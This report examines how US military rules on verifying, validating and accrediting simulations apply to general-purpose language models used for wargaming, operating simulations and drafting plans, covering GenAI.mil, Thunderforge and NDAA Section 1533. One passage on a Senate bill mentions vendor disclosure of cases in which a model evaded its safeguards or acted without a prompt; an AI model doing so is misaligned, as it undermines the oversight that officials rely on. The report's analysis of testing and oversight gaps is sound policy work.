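# Verifying and accrediting general-purpose AI for use in military decisions

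## What accreditation is, and how the military uses general-purpose AI in decisions

In US military simulation, accreditation is the official certification that a model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. It is the last step of verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A), the process the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) uses to check the simulations that inform its decisions, such as which missile to buy, where to put a radar, or whether a war plan provides enough fuel. Engineers check the simulation, compare its output with what they know of the real world, and write up the results. An official then decides whether the Department may rely on it for the intended purpose.

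Military staffs now use general-purpose AI models for the same kind of work, including summarising reports, running wargames and drafting plans. These models, usually large language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. An accrediting official would need to know the range of tasks that such a model does well, but nobody has yet defined it.

### One missile simulation, from specification to approval

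A fly-out model for an air-defence missile calculates the missile's flight until it reaches the target or runs out of energy. The user enters the target's speed, altitude and distance. The governing Department of Defense instruction, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something. In the instruction's terms, the equations for thrust, drag and gravity are a model, and running them forward through time is a simulation.

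Verification means checking that a program matches its developer's description and specifications. If the specification for a missile simulation has drag rising steeply near the speed of sound, an engineer confirms that the code does the same. She may also halve the time step to see whether the computed path stays the same, or enter a case she can solve by hand, such as a shot with no air and no thrust, which should trace a parabola. None of these checks involves a real missile, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong if, for example, the specification contains a bad drag table.

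Validation should reveal the bad table. It determines how accurately the simulation represents the real world, by comparing it with what the Department calls a referent, a codified body of knowledge about the thing being modelled. Here the referent would be tracking data from test firings, wind-tunnel measurements and records of the motor burning on a test stand. Suppose a real missile took 31 seconds to cover a distance that the simulation predicted it would cover in 30 (the figures are invented). The engineer could measure the one-second error using the tracking data, but could not determine from that data whether the error is acceptable.

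Whether a simulation is valid depends on its specific intended use, which is a detailed written statement of the class of problem, how the user will apply the simulation and what kind of output the user will rely on. For example, an officer choosing between two sites for a missile battery might run several thousand randomly varied engagements at each site and compare the share of targets within reach. An error of one second in the simulation hardly changes that share. But if an engineer uses the same program to set a timed fuze against a target closing at a kilometre a second, the same error means missing by a kilometre. The Department therefore defines validation from the perspective of the specific intended use, and the same program with the same test firings can be valid for one use and invalid for another.

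The accreditation authority, the person or organisation responsible for approving the use, decides based on acceptance criteria, the standards that the simulation must meet. One criterion might require the predicted flight time to be within 5% of the measured one in nine firings out of ten. If the authority approves the use, the officer may use that version of the program to site his battery, but the fuze engineer must justify her use separately.

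The Department of Defense says it requires all this to establish the basis for credible modelling and simulation. People mostly use simulations where they cannot try the real thing, since nobody can fire five thousand missiles to choose a site or fight a war to test the plan for it. Somebody has to check the simulation beforehand, because a bad one produces graphs as convincing as a good one's and may otherwise go unnoticed until the decision has failed.

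### Two other approvals that go by similar names

On 31 August 2026 the Department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined the list of tools approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), describes both products as accredited to handle Controlled Unclassified Information at Impact Level 5. Controlled Unclassified Information is sensitive but unclassified government information, and Impact Level 5 is a grade of security for the cloud services that hold it. This is a common use of "accredited", but it differs from the sense used in this report.

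A security authorisation of this sort is permission to run software on a network. Before granting it, officials ask whether the software will leak data or let an intruder in, and which information users may type into it. When GenAI.mil opened with a version of Gemini, an account from Joint Base San Antonio noted a green banner at the top of the page reminding users what they could and could not share. The authorisation does not settle whether a staff officer may rely on the model's output, since even a fully secure model can still report a bridge that does not exist.

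For an operational test report, testers put a whole system, crew included, through conditions close to those of combat and report how well it worked. Other officials then act on their findings. Simulations provide supporting evidence, because a test range can stage only a limited number of engagements and a fly-out model can fill in the rest. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Department's senior official for such testing, sets the policy on verifying and validating simulations used this way. A single missile programme might thus need a security authorisation for the fly-out software, an accreditation of that software for use in the test, and a test report on the missile, and having one does not remove the need for the others.

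For the models on GenAI.mil, the approvals in the Department's announcements and the press are security authorisations.

### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

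A low temperature, T, puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The scores come from training, first on an enormous body of text and then on examples and feedback that teach the model to follow instructions. The model summarises an intelligence report using this general training, not a procedure written for the task, so it can also do unrelated tasks such as writing a poem.

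Answers therefore change from run to run. Suppose a model is drafting an enemy commander's next move, and the next word has a 0.7 probability of being "withdraw" and a 0.3 probability of being "attack". About three runs in ten will choose "attack". The rest of the draft builds on that word, so the drafts increasingly differ. Operators can remove most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Some variation remains because servers may do the arithmetic in a different order from one run to the next, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

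Differences in wording can also change the model's answer, and no setting prevents this. A person would read "List the threats in this report" and "Does this report mention any threats?" as nearly the same request, but the model computes different scores for them, so its answers may not agree.

Johansson and Riihonen (2025), two researchers at Tampere University in Finland, asked Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, about its own military uses. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* reports that when they asked which documents would be worth summarising, Copilot listed manuals, operational reports and intelligence briefings. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list also included after-action reviews and virtual-reality simulations. They call this inconsistency a major concern for any application. They also found that Copilot summarised a handbook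 and a mission report well. The trial was informal and the model is now old. Its successors make fewer mistakes, but they still sample tokens from a probability distribution, so their answers can vary.

An ordinary simulation can be random too. The program the officer uses to site his battery may draw gusts of wind at random. Nobody chose the 0.7, but an analyst chose the distribution of gusts, can print it out, and can replay any run from its starting number.

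### Player, analyst, staff officer

In a wargame, a general-purpose model can play a person or a force. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that works for the military, connected language models to AFSIM, a program that defence analysts use to model weapons platforms and simulate conflicts. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes a hypothetical conflict the team built, with two friendly players and one enemy. Each player decides on troop movements and the use of technology, and each can be a human or a language model. A language model playing the enemy represents how an adversary decides, and in that respect it is fairly close to what the Department means by a model.

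In the same project, a language model operated a conventional simulation from outside. Normally a human analyst writes down how each platform should behave, codes this into AFSIM, runs it and studies the output to see what performed best. The laboratory gave that job to a language model and judged the trial a clear success. It reports gains in time, with a new scenario running in under two weeks and a planning cycle that could shrink from months to a few days. Accuracy matters at least as much. A validated missile model inside AFSIM is no less accurate when a language model runs it, but the language model can set it up with the wrong radar height or misread the results, and accreditation of the missile model would not cover either mistake.

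The Air Force has used AI in wargaming through WarMatrix, a system that combines AI with the service's existing models, data and workflows. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* describes its use in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. Players completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time, and physics-based simulation informed the adjudication, the ruling on what each move achieved. The Air Force presents human judgment as central to that ruling.

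The third job is to read reports, summarise them and draft options, as a junior staff officer would. The military calls candidate plans courses of action (COAs), and the Army Research Laboratory has built an experimental tool, COA-GPT, to help develop them. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes trials of the tool in real-time planning at Fort Irwin, California, this July.

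Thunderforge is the larger effort. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Department, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system combines Scale AI's agents (models set up to carry out tasks in several steps) with Microsoft's language models and a software platform from the defence firm Anduril. The first customers were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters for US forces in those regions. Defense One (2025) quotes the unit's list of purposes, which includes campaign development, allocating resources across a theatre, and strategic assessment.

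The agents criticise war plans. Several work in parallel on different military domains and flag weaknesses that the human planners may have missed, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of this in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The agents were eventually meant to query internal databases and run the Department's own simulations too. In an interview carried by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, described combining existing reasoning models with Thunderforge's agents, simulation and assessment of courses of action for the annual Pacific Sentry exercise. One product can therefore draft plans, criticise them and run simulations, and a reviewer would have to examine each of those jobs separately.

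This autumn the vendor, Scale AI, offered a performance figure in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, marketing material that promises results from both commands. The 36% is a saving in planning time and doesn't measure whether the plans are better or worse.

GenAI.mil has spread much further. It opened in December 2025, and by June 2026 the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office had counted over 1.6 million users. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, put the number at 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel, with about half a million using generative AI nearly every day. Within two days, Graham (2026) reported a higher number, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures cannot both be right if they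 count users the same way, since one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal. A fair estimate seems to be that between half and two-thirds of the workforce has used it.

These people probably use it mostly for routine work. A person familiar with the uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, that the great majority of military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. But some uses are close to operational decisions. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress in May that the portal had more than 60,000 agents, and gave real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict as one example of their work. He reported 1.2 million users at that point and training for a little over 30,000 people, or about one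 user in forty. Mazol said in September that frontier models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks.

Stanley's testimony also cited Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, as proof that AI-enabled warfare works. The question, he wrote, was now "not whether it works, but rather how it can be scaled". Four months later, Harper reports, he told a conference that the Department had to be more deliberate about making sure its models were fit for purpose. He was concerned about the shortage of computing power and wanted models of the right size to reduce running costs, although an accrediting official could have used the same words.

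### A model with no edges

The missile's designers know the range of targets it engages, for example those moving at 100 to 1,000 metres a second, from ground level up to 20 kilometres, at distances of 5 to 60 kilometres. Ten values of each make a thousand combinations, which a computer can simulate overnight, and testers can spot-check a few with live firings. Engineers can use physics to infer most of the results between the tested values, because a target at 410 metres a second will behave much like one at 400 or 420. They also know where this doesn't hold, such as around the speed of sound. Programmers can make the software refuse inputs outside the range, such as an altitude of 40 kilometres.

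A general-purpose model accepts any request, and no tester could list all the requests that make sense. Twenty words from a vocabulary of ten thousand can make 10^80 different strings, though nearly all of them are gibberish. The number of possible requests is perhaps a smaller problem than the lack of a scale for comparing them. A missile's speed and altitude also take infinitely many values, but a tester can place a new value between two tested ones. Requests have no such scale, and a single "not" may matter more than ten added pages. A tester who has seen the model correctly summarise two reports about a river crossing cannot say how similar that is to summarising three reports, one of which contradicts the others.

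General-purpose AI also has no fixed limit, such as an altitude of 40 kilometres, at which the software stops. Developers train their models to decline some requests and to admit doubt, but a model used beyond what it does well will often answer as fluently and confidently as before, which gives the reader no sign that the answer is less reliable.

Under VV&A, someone is supposed to state the use first and then work out the range to test. With GenAI.mil, the Department released the tool first, and well over a million people decide how to use it as they type. Whoever seeks accreditation for a general-purpose model will have to set the limits of that range, which physics and the designers had already set for the missile before testing began.

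## Finding the rules that apply and the official who can accredit

An officer who wants accreditation for a missile simulation can look up which rule applies and who must sign. For a general-purpose model, the answer depends on what the model is used for. Existing rules clearly cover a model that plays an enemy force in a wargame, and they cover some of the work of a model that operates a conventional simulation. No rule clearly covers a model that summarises reports and drafts plans, which is probably the most common use of the three.

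### What the simulation instruction covers

DoD Instruction 5000.61, which took effect on 17 September 2024, binds every part of the Department of Defense, including the services, the defence agencies and the combatant commands, which are headquarters such as Indo-Pacific Command. It covers any model or simulation, along with its data, that supports the Department's processes, products or decisions, whether run by the Department or by a contractor on its behalf. Such a model must be verified and validated throughout its life, and accredited for a specific intended use. The instruction does not mention AI, so it neither includes nor excludes language models by name.

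The instruction separates the accreditation authority from a validation authority, which decides whether the model represents the real world accurately enough for the intended use. The Department names the offices responsible for validation. The Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on how a model represents non-US forces and capabilities, and US national and joint intelligence processes. The Defense Health Agency makes it for medical simulation, and each service or command makes it for its own forces in models that several organisations share. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for terrain.

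The Department names no office to accredit models. The head of each component (a service, command or agency) must assign someone to ensure that the models it uses are accredited, and the component that builds, changes or uses a model must provide the resources. The component using a model therefore approves it. If Indo-Pacific Command wanted its planning tool accredited, the commander or someone the commander appointed would accredit it, and Scale AI, which built the tool, could not.

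All these duties depend on whether the software is a model in the instruction's sense, a representation "of a system, entity, phenomenon, or process".

### Playing the enemy

There is a strong case that a language model playing an enemy commander is a model in the instruction's sense, because it represents a real person, and a reviewer can at least ask how closely its decisions resemble that person's. The instruction doesn't cover the retired colonel who usually plays the enemy, because he is not a mathematical representation, so the fact that nobody accredits him doesn't exempt a language model that takes his place. The two also differ in practice, because copies of one language model could play the enemy at every command and repeat the same mistake in every game.

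A single game may need several validators. Suppose language models act as all three players in the Johns Hopkins laboratory's hypothetical conflict, and the two friendly forces are the US Navy and the Australian navy. The Defense Intelligence Agency would have final authority to validate the models playing the enemy and the Australians, because its authority covers all non-US forces. The US Navy would validate the model playing its own forces.

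The agency's authority covers "forces and capabilities". That phrase fits the number and range of an enemy brigade's missiles. It fits less well the question of whether the enemy's president would mobilise after a blockade, which is the kind of question wargamers mainly want a language model for. An organiser could ask the agency to rule on both, but it might reasonably reply that a head of state's decisions are outside its remit, and the instruction does not assign questions about them to anyone else.

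A second rule applies if the game helps to test a weapon. DoD Manual 5000.102, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations whose results stand in for live data in an operational or live-fire test. Live-fire tests measure how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. Testers of an air-defence missile cannot stage a raid by 200 aircraft, for example, so they might simulate one and let a language model command it. The accreditation authority would then be the operational test agency, or the live-fire test organisation if the results served a live-fire test.

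For programmes on the oversight list of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, accreditation must come before the runs whose results will count, unless the Director approves a waiver. The manual also sets technical requirements for sample size, extrapolation and other matters. It does not cover a command's own planning wargame, because that does not test a system. The manual cites the 2009 version of Instruction 5000.61, which the Department had replaced three months before issuing the manual, so readers should use the 2024 text.

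### Operating a simulation

AFSIM, the conflict simulation in the Johns Hopkins project, clearly falls under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61. It is less clear whether the language model that operates it does. On one reading, the language model has replaced the analyst and represents nothing, so the instruction doesn't cover it, just as it didn't cover the analyst. On another, the language model writes part of the simulation. The instruction covers "associated data" as well as models, and a scenario file containing the height of a radar is associated data, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The language model may also write the code for how each platform behaves. If that code makes a foreign destroyer turn away from an approaching missile, the language model has written a representation of a foreign force, over which the Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority.

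The second reading fits the text better, but it is awkward in practice. It covers what the language model writes but not the language model itself, so somebody would have to check the inputs for every new scenario. A full review of each one could use up much of the time that the language model saves. A command might instead accredit the language model and the simulation together for a defined class of scenarios. The policy describes VV&A as flexible and tailorable, which may allow this, but it contains no procedure for it. Neither reading covers the last step, in which the language model summarizes the results for the staff and identifies the option that did best.

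### Drafting plans

The definition is hardest to apply to a model that drafts plans. One argument for including it is that a language model represents a process, namely how people write, because developers fit it to an enormous amount of human writing. That process includes how staff officers write plans, and the definition does not require that the developers meant to represent it.

A better argument is that a language model used in planning can answer the same questions as a simulation. A line in a plan such as "the brigade crosses at the northern bridge by 0600" depends on how fast the brigade moves, how much weight the bridge can take and what the enemy does in the meantime. If planners took those answers from a movement simulation, the simulation would need accreditation. It would be odd to exempt a language model that supplies them just because it may not show any calculation.

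The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, may also read the term broadly. Its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the instruction's definition of a model in a note to a figure on the Department's AI activities, but a GAO note does not bind the Department.

One argument against the broad reading is that validation compares a representation with the thing it represents, but a plan is a proposal, so nothing yet exists to compare it with. Two very different plans for the same river crossing can both be good without either being more accurate. The broad reading would also cover too much, including spell-checkers, which are mathematical and reflect how people write but which nobody thinks need accreditation.

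The Department of Defense also has a separate term, "AI model", for this kind of software. DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines an AI model as a component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. The definition does not require the component to represent anything. The manual refers simulations to Instruction 5000.61 for accreditation but treats AI models as things to test. Different offices issued the two documents, so the wording isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the testers saw two kinds of software.

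The case against applying Instruction 5000.61 seems stronger for drafting and summarising than for forecasting. A summary can be checked against the reports it draws on, but nobody calls it a simulation. If a tool predicts that one plan will lose three ships and another seven, it is representing a battle, and the instruction ought to apply. Indo-Pacific Command wanted Thunderforge to help assess courses of action as well as criticise plans, and an officer on GenAI.mil can go from a summary to a forecast in one conversation. The instruction would then cover some uses of a single product but not others.

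No clear rule requires a commander to seek accreditation for a planning tool, but a commander can demand it without waiting for a ruling. Each component writes its own guidance on VV&A, and nothing in the instruction forbids such a demand. The commander can also ask the policy branch of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Department's central AI office, which rules apply. Officials told GAO that this branch compares AI uses with existing policy to find gaps.

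### The AI testing manual leaves out generative AI

A planning tool is an AI-enabled system even if it is not a simulation, so Manual 5000.101 seems the obvious one to apply. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets out how operational testers should judge AI in systems that the Department buys. Testers must hold back independent test data that the developer has never seen. They must also test the AI as part of the whole system and with its human users, and support monitoring after fielding. The manual gives them access to the developer's training data. Most of these provisions would suit a planning tool well.

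Its second paragraph on scope, however, excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense wrote that it would update the manual when test procedures for these had matured. Until then, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". Large language models are excluded because they generate text, and usually also because their developers train them partly by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs). The manual still requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, a requirement evidently written with language models in mind. Its glossary defines hallucinations as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

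The exclusion means that testers of generative models don't have to follow the manual's AI-specific procedures, though they still could. Even without the exclusion, testing under the manual would produce only a report, and nobody has the power under the manual to accredit an AI model for a planning staff.

Two years later, the exclusion still appears to stand. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Department's buyers, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no new edition of Manual 5000.101 or 5000.102. This is weak evidence, because the log also omits the manuals' original release.

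The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), added in February 2025, covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. In a webinar about the guidebook, CSIAC (2025), an information centre for the Department, explained that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks how to do it. A guidebook can therefore help a tester choose methods, but it cannot create a duty to test or designate an official to approve the result. The webinar already included an invitation to work on a second version. On its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Department of Defense office behind the guidebook describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging.

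Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is better known than any of these but adds little here, because a model that drafts a plan for a human commander is not a weapon. The directive governs weapons, especially those that can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and it requires senior officials to review many of these before development and again before fielding. If the same model passed targets directly to an autonomous weapon, it would become part of that weapon, and the directive would matter a great deal.

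### What Congress has ordered

Congress has started to fill the gap with Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The section orders the Secretary to set up a cross-functional team, a group drawn from several parts of the Department, under the Chief Digital and AI Officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Department uses. There are four deadlines:

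- 1 June 2026, to establish the team
- 1 January 2027, to designate "functional leads", the organisations responsible for AI in a particular area of work
- 1 June 2027, to complete the framework
- 1 January 2028, to finish assessing every major AI system

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements, security requirements, and methods and time periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of the use, and develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses. That last duty comes closest to accreditation. Like Instruction 5000.61, it applies approval to the use, and it has no exclusion for generative AI.

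There may be too many uses to review one at a time. Officials told GAO that the Department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, whereas Stanley testified in May that GenAI.mil alone had more than 60,000 agents. Many of these agents are probably trivial or near-duplicates, but a process built to review hundreds of uses could not handle tens of thousands.

The list of required members omits the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who wrote the manuals on testing AI and accrediting simulations for tests, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has final authority on questions about foreign forces. The Secretary may add other members, and adding both would be sensible.

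A "major" system must meet three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is high-impact under federal information-security law or whose compromise would do serious harm. It must have at least 500 users a year in the Department. And it must support military operations, training or planning, or a function such as human resources. Systems that are used only for research or testing are exempt.

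GenAI.mil has well over a million users, so it almost certainly qualifies as a major system. A tool that drafts war plans for 40 officers at one headquarters would have too few users to qualify, however serious its mistakes. The first condition is about security, and AGORA's text has no similar condition for the harm a wrong answer could do. The team has to write the framework for all the models the Department uses, so the framework can still cover smaller systems, but only major ones have a deadline for assessment. The section also doesn't stop the Department from using a system that has failed its assessment or not yet had one.

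There appears to be no public record of whether the Department met the first deadline. The law requires a briefing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each step, but no public announcement. There are reasons to doubt that the work is going smoothly, though they don't prove that the team is late or missing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office that would lead the work had filled three of ten authorised posts for overseeing responsible use of AI. GAO found that CDAO had not defined roles or meeting frequency for another forum, which handles responsible-AI issues.

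The office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), following an order by President Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". The change does not alter existing rules (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026), so the duties in Section 1533 presumably stay with the same office. Its website now lists only Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, and his deputy. It does not identify who runs the team or who will be functional lead for planning.

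The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists other relevant parts of the same act, including a security policy for all the Department's AI (Section 1512) and isolated computing environments for experiments (Section 1534). Section 6603, which concerns the intelligence agencies, calls for policies on testing standards that cover performance and trustworthiness for common uses of AI. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who summarises reports with a language model may therefore come under different standards from a staff officer who does the same at Indo-Pacific Command.

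### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January, three weeks after the act became law, the Secretary issued an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). It orders CDAO to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The Secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

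Speed has some value because models improve quickly, and an officer restricted to an accredited model from last year may get worse answers than a colleague with an unaccredited one from last month. But the schedule leaves little time for checking. Under Manual 5000.102, testers of a programme on the oversight list must submit their verification and validation plan at least 30 days before the test, accreditation or runs for record. Those 30 days cover only the review of a plan, yet the strategy allows the same time for the whole process of getting a model from public release to military users. The two timelines can be compatible if officials decide separately whether to give users access to a model and whether to permit them to rely on it, but the strategy does not discuss this.

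Its passage on testing is ambiguous. The Secretary, Pete Hegseth, calls for the elimination of "blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting, hiring and other policies that slow experiments and fielding. This could mean removing whatever holds up testing, or it could mean that testing is itself a blocker. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes remarks in which he used a similar list, with the same ambiguity, and described barriers in these areas as operational risks.

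The strategy does require some measurement. CDAO must track how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and what effect they have on the mission, and must write criteria for experiments. Within 90 days, it must also set benchmarks for "model objectivity", a term the Department of War ties to removing ideological tuning. Accuracy at a particular staff task could come under mission effect, but the memorandum does not list it separately. It also does not mention VV&A, although its seven lead projects include Ender's Foundry, which is for AI-enabled simulation, and Agent Network, which covers decision support from campaign planning onwards.

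The power to waive rules may matter more than the wording on tests. The strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, led by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Instruction 5000.61, the main rule on accreditation, gets its authority from the Under Secretary's own charter, not from a law that orders accreditation, so the board could probably waive it. The Under Secretary also issued that instruction, oversees developmental testing and, since August 2025, has had CDAO under him, as GAO records. The board can't waive Section 1533, because Congress enacted it.

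### Bills before Congress

The authorization act for fiscal 2027 could change these duties. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Senate bill is S. 4784 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). Unless the final act amends Section 1533, the 2027 and 2028 deadlines remain.

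A separate Senate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would make vendors supply more information. Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) proposed it in October. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Department, among other conditions. These companies would have to disclose who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), past security incidents, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would also have to report national security incidents within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

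An accrediting official could use such reports, especially to learn of newly discovered faults in a model already in service. But these reports would not show how often the model misreads an intelligence report. Vincent describes duties to report and certify, but nothing that would make anyone responsible for approving a military use.

The table is current as of December 2026. A model that plays a force in a weapon test has its own row because different officials approve that use.

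| Role of the general-purpose model | Governing rule | Approving official | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a force in a wargame | Instruction 5000.61 | The component using the model accredits. The Defense Intelligence Agency validates non-US forces, and each service or command validates its own in shared models | Political decisions may fall outside "forces and capabilities" |
| Plays a force in a simulation that replaces live test data | Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102 | Operational test agency or live-fire test organisation | No procedures specific to generative AI |
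| Operates a conventional simulation | Instruction 5000.61, for the simulation and its data | The component using the simulation | Reaches the inputs that the language model writes, but not the language model or its reading of the results |
| Summarises reports and drafts plans | None clearly. Instruction 5000.61 arguably applies to forecasts of outcomes, and Section 1533 will apply to major systems | None named. A component head may appoint one, and functional leads are due by 1 January 2027 | Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, and the Section 1533 framework is not due until June 2027 |

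## Stating the intended use of a model built for no particular use

A commander who wants a planning tool accredited must first write down what the staff will use it for. Under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, this statement has three parts. The first is the class of problem, such as a decision about fielding equipment or a study of trade-offs. The second is how the user will apply the model, for example with people or hardware taking part in the run, or by running it many times with random variations (the Monte Carlo approach). The third is the kind of output, such as engineering measures, statistical metrics or visualisations.

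An officer siting a missile battery can state the intended use of a model in one sentence, and any reader can see that that use does not include setting a fuze.

"Decision support", the usual description of a general-purpose model on a military staff, does not specify the problem, how the staff will apply the model, or what form the output will take. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed mostly American products advertised under that name. The advertised tasks range from summarising news coverage and mapping supply chains to matching weapons with targets and forecasting popular uprisings. These are different classes of problem, and a product that handles one well may handle another badly. An analyst might check each answer against its sources, or a commander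 might read it on the way into a meeting. The output could be a map, a summary, a plan or a probability.

The security approvals for GenAI.mil restrict what data users may enter but not what they may ask, so they do not serve as a statement of intended use. For example, a planner could comply with them while pasting in an unclassified bus timetable and asking where riots will break out.

### What CSET says about scope

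Probasco and colleagues list scope first among the things a commander should examine. Some tools have a very narrow scope, such as software that finds a sniper's blind spots in an image. They argue that the better defined a tool's scope is, the more confident a commander can be of using it only in situations where it has been tested.

A system can be used outside its intended scope even when the task stays the same. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may not spot them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. In their view, predictions need extra scrutiny unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data, as a forecast of where a ballistic missile will land does. Some uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do next remains however much data the staff collects, just as someone who has tossed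 a coin ten thousand times can be sure it is fair and still not know how the next toss will land.

Probasco and colleagues do not think language models are inherently inappropriate for decision support, but they worry that a chatbot's conversational manner makes it seem able to do anything. Some early demonstrations presented an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. Probasco and colleagues expect that, without clear boundaries, operators will unknowingly use such a system in ways nobody has validated. They therefore want clear guidelines for use, backed by limits in the software. Models have improved a great deal since their report appeared in April 2025, which probably makes it harder for operators to notice when they have gone beyond validated uses, because they see fewer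 mistakes that would prompt them to check.

### An assistant for evacuating a city

The following invented example also applies to the later steps of accreditation. Fighting has begun near a coastal city, and a military headquarters must plan the evacuation of its civilians. Units and aid agencies send in situation reports, short messages about matters such as open roads, damaged bridges, available buses and the number of people waiting at each assembly point. An assistant built on a general-purpose model reads the reports and drafts three courses of action.

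A bad statement of the assistant's intended use might read: "The assistant provides AI-enabled decision support to commanders and staff, improving the speed and quality of evacuation planning." This excludes nothing, and would even cover a general asking which militia will attack first. A tester also could not design a test from it, because it does not specify the assistant's inputs, its outputs or what would count as a bad answer.

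A good statement is longer:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Problem | Drafting initial options for moving up to 20,000 civilians out of one named city, by road and sea, within 72 hours |
| Users | Twelve planning officers in the headquarters' evacuation cell, trained on the assistant and able to open the original reports |
| Inputs | Up to 40 situation reports in English, none more than 24 hours old, and a list of constraints and assumptions that the chief planner enters |
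| Application | An officer runs the assistant once per planning cycle, checks every cited fact against its report, and recalculates travel times from the staff's own movement tables |
| Outputs | Three courses of action of one page each, with assembly points, routes, vehicles and timings, citing a report for every fact |
| Decision informed | Which options the cell develops in detail. The commander chooses later, from the developed plans |
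| Excluded requests | Predicting what armed groups or crowds will do, ranking the options, estimating casualties, selecting targets, writing orders, and planning for any other city or operation |

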